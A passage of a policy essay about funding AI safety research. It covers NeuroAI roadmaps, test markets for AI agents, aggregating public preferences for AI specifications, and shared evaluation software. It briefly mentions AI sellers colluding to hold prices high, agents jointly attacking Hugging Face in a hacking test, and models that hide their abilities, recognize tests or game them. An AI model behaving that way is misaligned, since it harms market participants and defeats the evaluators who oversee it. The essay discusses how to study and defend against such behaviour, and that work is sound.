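*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) shows why a funder should not apply the test to a whole field at once. Its contributors came from universities, brain-research institutes and foundations, and included staff of Convergent Research and E11 Bio. They argued that the human brain is a useful model for safe AI because people cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without much danger and cooperate. Their roadmap evaluates five paths:

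- copying how the brain represents and processes information
- building senses and movement from data on brains and bodies
- training existing AI models further on brain data
- using neuroscientists' methods to study what happens inside AI models
- building larger systems inspired by theories of human thought

Each path suits a different kind of funding. Collecting large amounts of brain data suits an FRO such as E11 because it takes years of engineering and produces data that other researchers can check and reuse. A convergence grant would let neuroscientists test their methods on openly available AI models. Building larger brain-inspired systems would take much more computing, and is the most likely of the five paths to make AI more capable without making it safer.

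The roadmap's outcome is harder to judge than the Great Refactor's, because its five research paths can't succeed or fail together. IFP reports that E11's leader is still working on cheaper brain maps, but E11 began three years before the roadmap, so its work can't be credited to the roadmap. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) argues for the field partly by citing new AI architectures and national competitiveness. Its passage on safety warns about risks from NeuroAI systems themselves, such as robots that keep learning after certification. A funder that wants safety results from this field should therefore choose one path and say what safety result it expects.

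### Failures among interacting agents

A program manager is the best choice for research on how AI agents go wrong together. Economists, security engineers and machine learning researchers have different ideas about how to prevent such failures, and all need somewhere to test them. The designers of a simulated market know facts that are hidden in a real one, so an outsider can check some of the results.

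Suppose several AI sellers in a simulated market each pay £6 for a product. Competition should keep the price close to £6. If the price settles at £9 whenever the test is repeated, something has gone wrong. The researchers can then try a remedy, such as limiting what the sellers can see of each other's prices, and measure how far the price falls. A team that did not build the market can repeat the test.

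This method works only for failures that somebody has thought of. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face together were in a test of hacking skill, not of how agents organize themselves. A manager can reduce the problem by paying one team to look for new failures while others try to prevent the known ones, as HACMS did with its red team, but a red team will never find everything that millions of agents might do.

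Frontier AI will change the agents but probably won't remove the problem, because smarter sellers may be better at keeping prices high. The test market should therefore make it easy to swap in new models. Researchers can learn a lot through ordinary paid access to the models, since the failures show up in what agents do. Records of agents' behavior in real markets would be even more useful, and a program manager is better placed than a single professor to ask companies for them.

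ARIA's Scaling Trust has much of this structure, including a shared arena, but discourages proposals that focus too much on safety. A funder could save money by paying for an extra safety team to use the arena. If researchers agreed on one standard test market, an FRO could maintain it. The Alignment Project already offers grants for purely theoretical questions, such as which kinds of market make collusion likely.

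### Whose preferences a specification should reflect

Ammann wants specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection." Safeguarded AI pays social scientists to work towards this goal. No outsider can easily check whether they have reached it, because reasonable rules for combining the same preferences can give different answers.

Suppose 100 patients choose between three policies for a medical AI system. Forty want it to send people to a doctor, 35 want it to give advice with warnings, and 25 want it to give full advice. If the most popular first choice wins, the AI sends people to a doctor. Advice with warnings could win under a rule that compares the policies in pairs. If the 25 prefer it to sending people to a doctor, it wins that comparison by 60 votes to 40. If the 40 prefer it to full advice, it wins that one by 75 to 25. An auditor can confirm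 that officials counted the votes correctly under either rule, but can't determine which rule they should have used.

Convergence funding fits this problem best. The disciplines have to agree on what would count as a good answer before anyone can set a milestone, and the team needs little engineering and no access to frontier models. Better AI could help interview thousands of people, but it can't settle how much each person's wishes should count. The team can therefore start slowly, and frontier AI is unlikely to make its work obsolete during a grant of up to five years.

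A manager who took on the problem anyway could use consistency as a milestone. If two randomly chosen groups from the same public produced very different specifications, the method would need more work. But a method can also produce the same unfair specification every time, so passing this test would not show that the method is fair.

The choice would change if a particular user needed the result. If a health regulator had to approve a medical AI system within two years, it could tell a program manager which patients to consult and what kind of result it could lawfully use. The manager could then pay several teams to try different methods. An FRO would make sense only after one method had worked in several places and people wanted free, reliable software for it. A philosopher who wants to know whether an ill-informed preference should count at all needs only an ordinary grant.

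### Shared tools for testing models

AI developers can get different results from the same model by testing it differently. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time. A company that asks each question once will report a failure rate of about 1%. A company that asks each question ten times and counts any harmful answer as a failure will report nearly 10%, assuming the answers are independent. A regulator comparing the two figures might think the second company's model was ten times as dangerous.

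Shared testing software would make such results comparable by running the same questions in the same way on every company's models and recording exactly what it did. An FRO suits the job because the software needs maintenance as companies change their systems, and a free tool can serve competing companies. An outsider can test the software by checking whether two laboratories using it get the same result from the same model. The Lean FRO is an encouraging precedent because rival AI companies already rely on its free proof checker.

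Frontier AI is a bigger problem for software that tests models than for Lean, because a test becomes useless when every model passes it or when models learn to recognize it, while a valid proof stays valid. The FRO should spend most of its effort on software that can run new tests, and let other people write the tests. It also needs a plan from the start for which organization will maintain the software permanently, since companies will still need to test models after the FRO's term ends.

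If researchers don't know how to measure something important, such as whether a model hides its abilities, a program manager should pay several teams to find out before an FRO builds anything. IFP has asked for proposals for standard defenses against models that game their tests, and for ways a company can prove that its computers run only models that have passed, without revealing the models.

AI companies are the obvious source of money for an FRO that builds testing tools, but they would then be paying for the software that tests their own products. OpenAI says its grant to the Alignment Project does not affect which projects win. A testing FRO could similarly promise that funders won't influence its work, though it would be wise to raise most of its money elsewhere. Access is harder to secure, because the most revealing tests may require a company to run the software on models it has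 not released, and some companies may refuse. A funder could wait to pay for the full FRO until two or three companies have signed contracts to use the software. If none will sign, better software won't help unless the law requires companies to run the tests.
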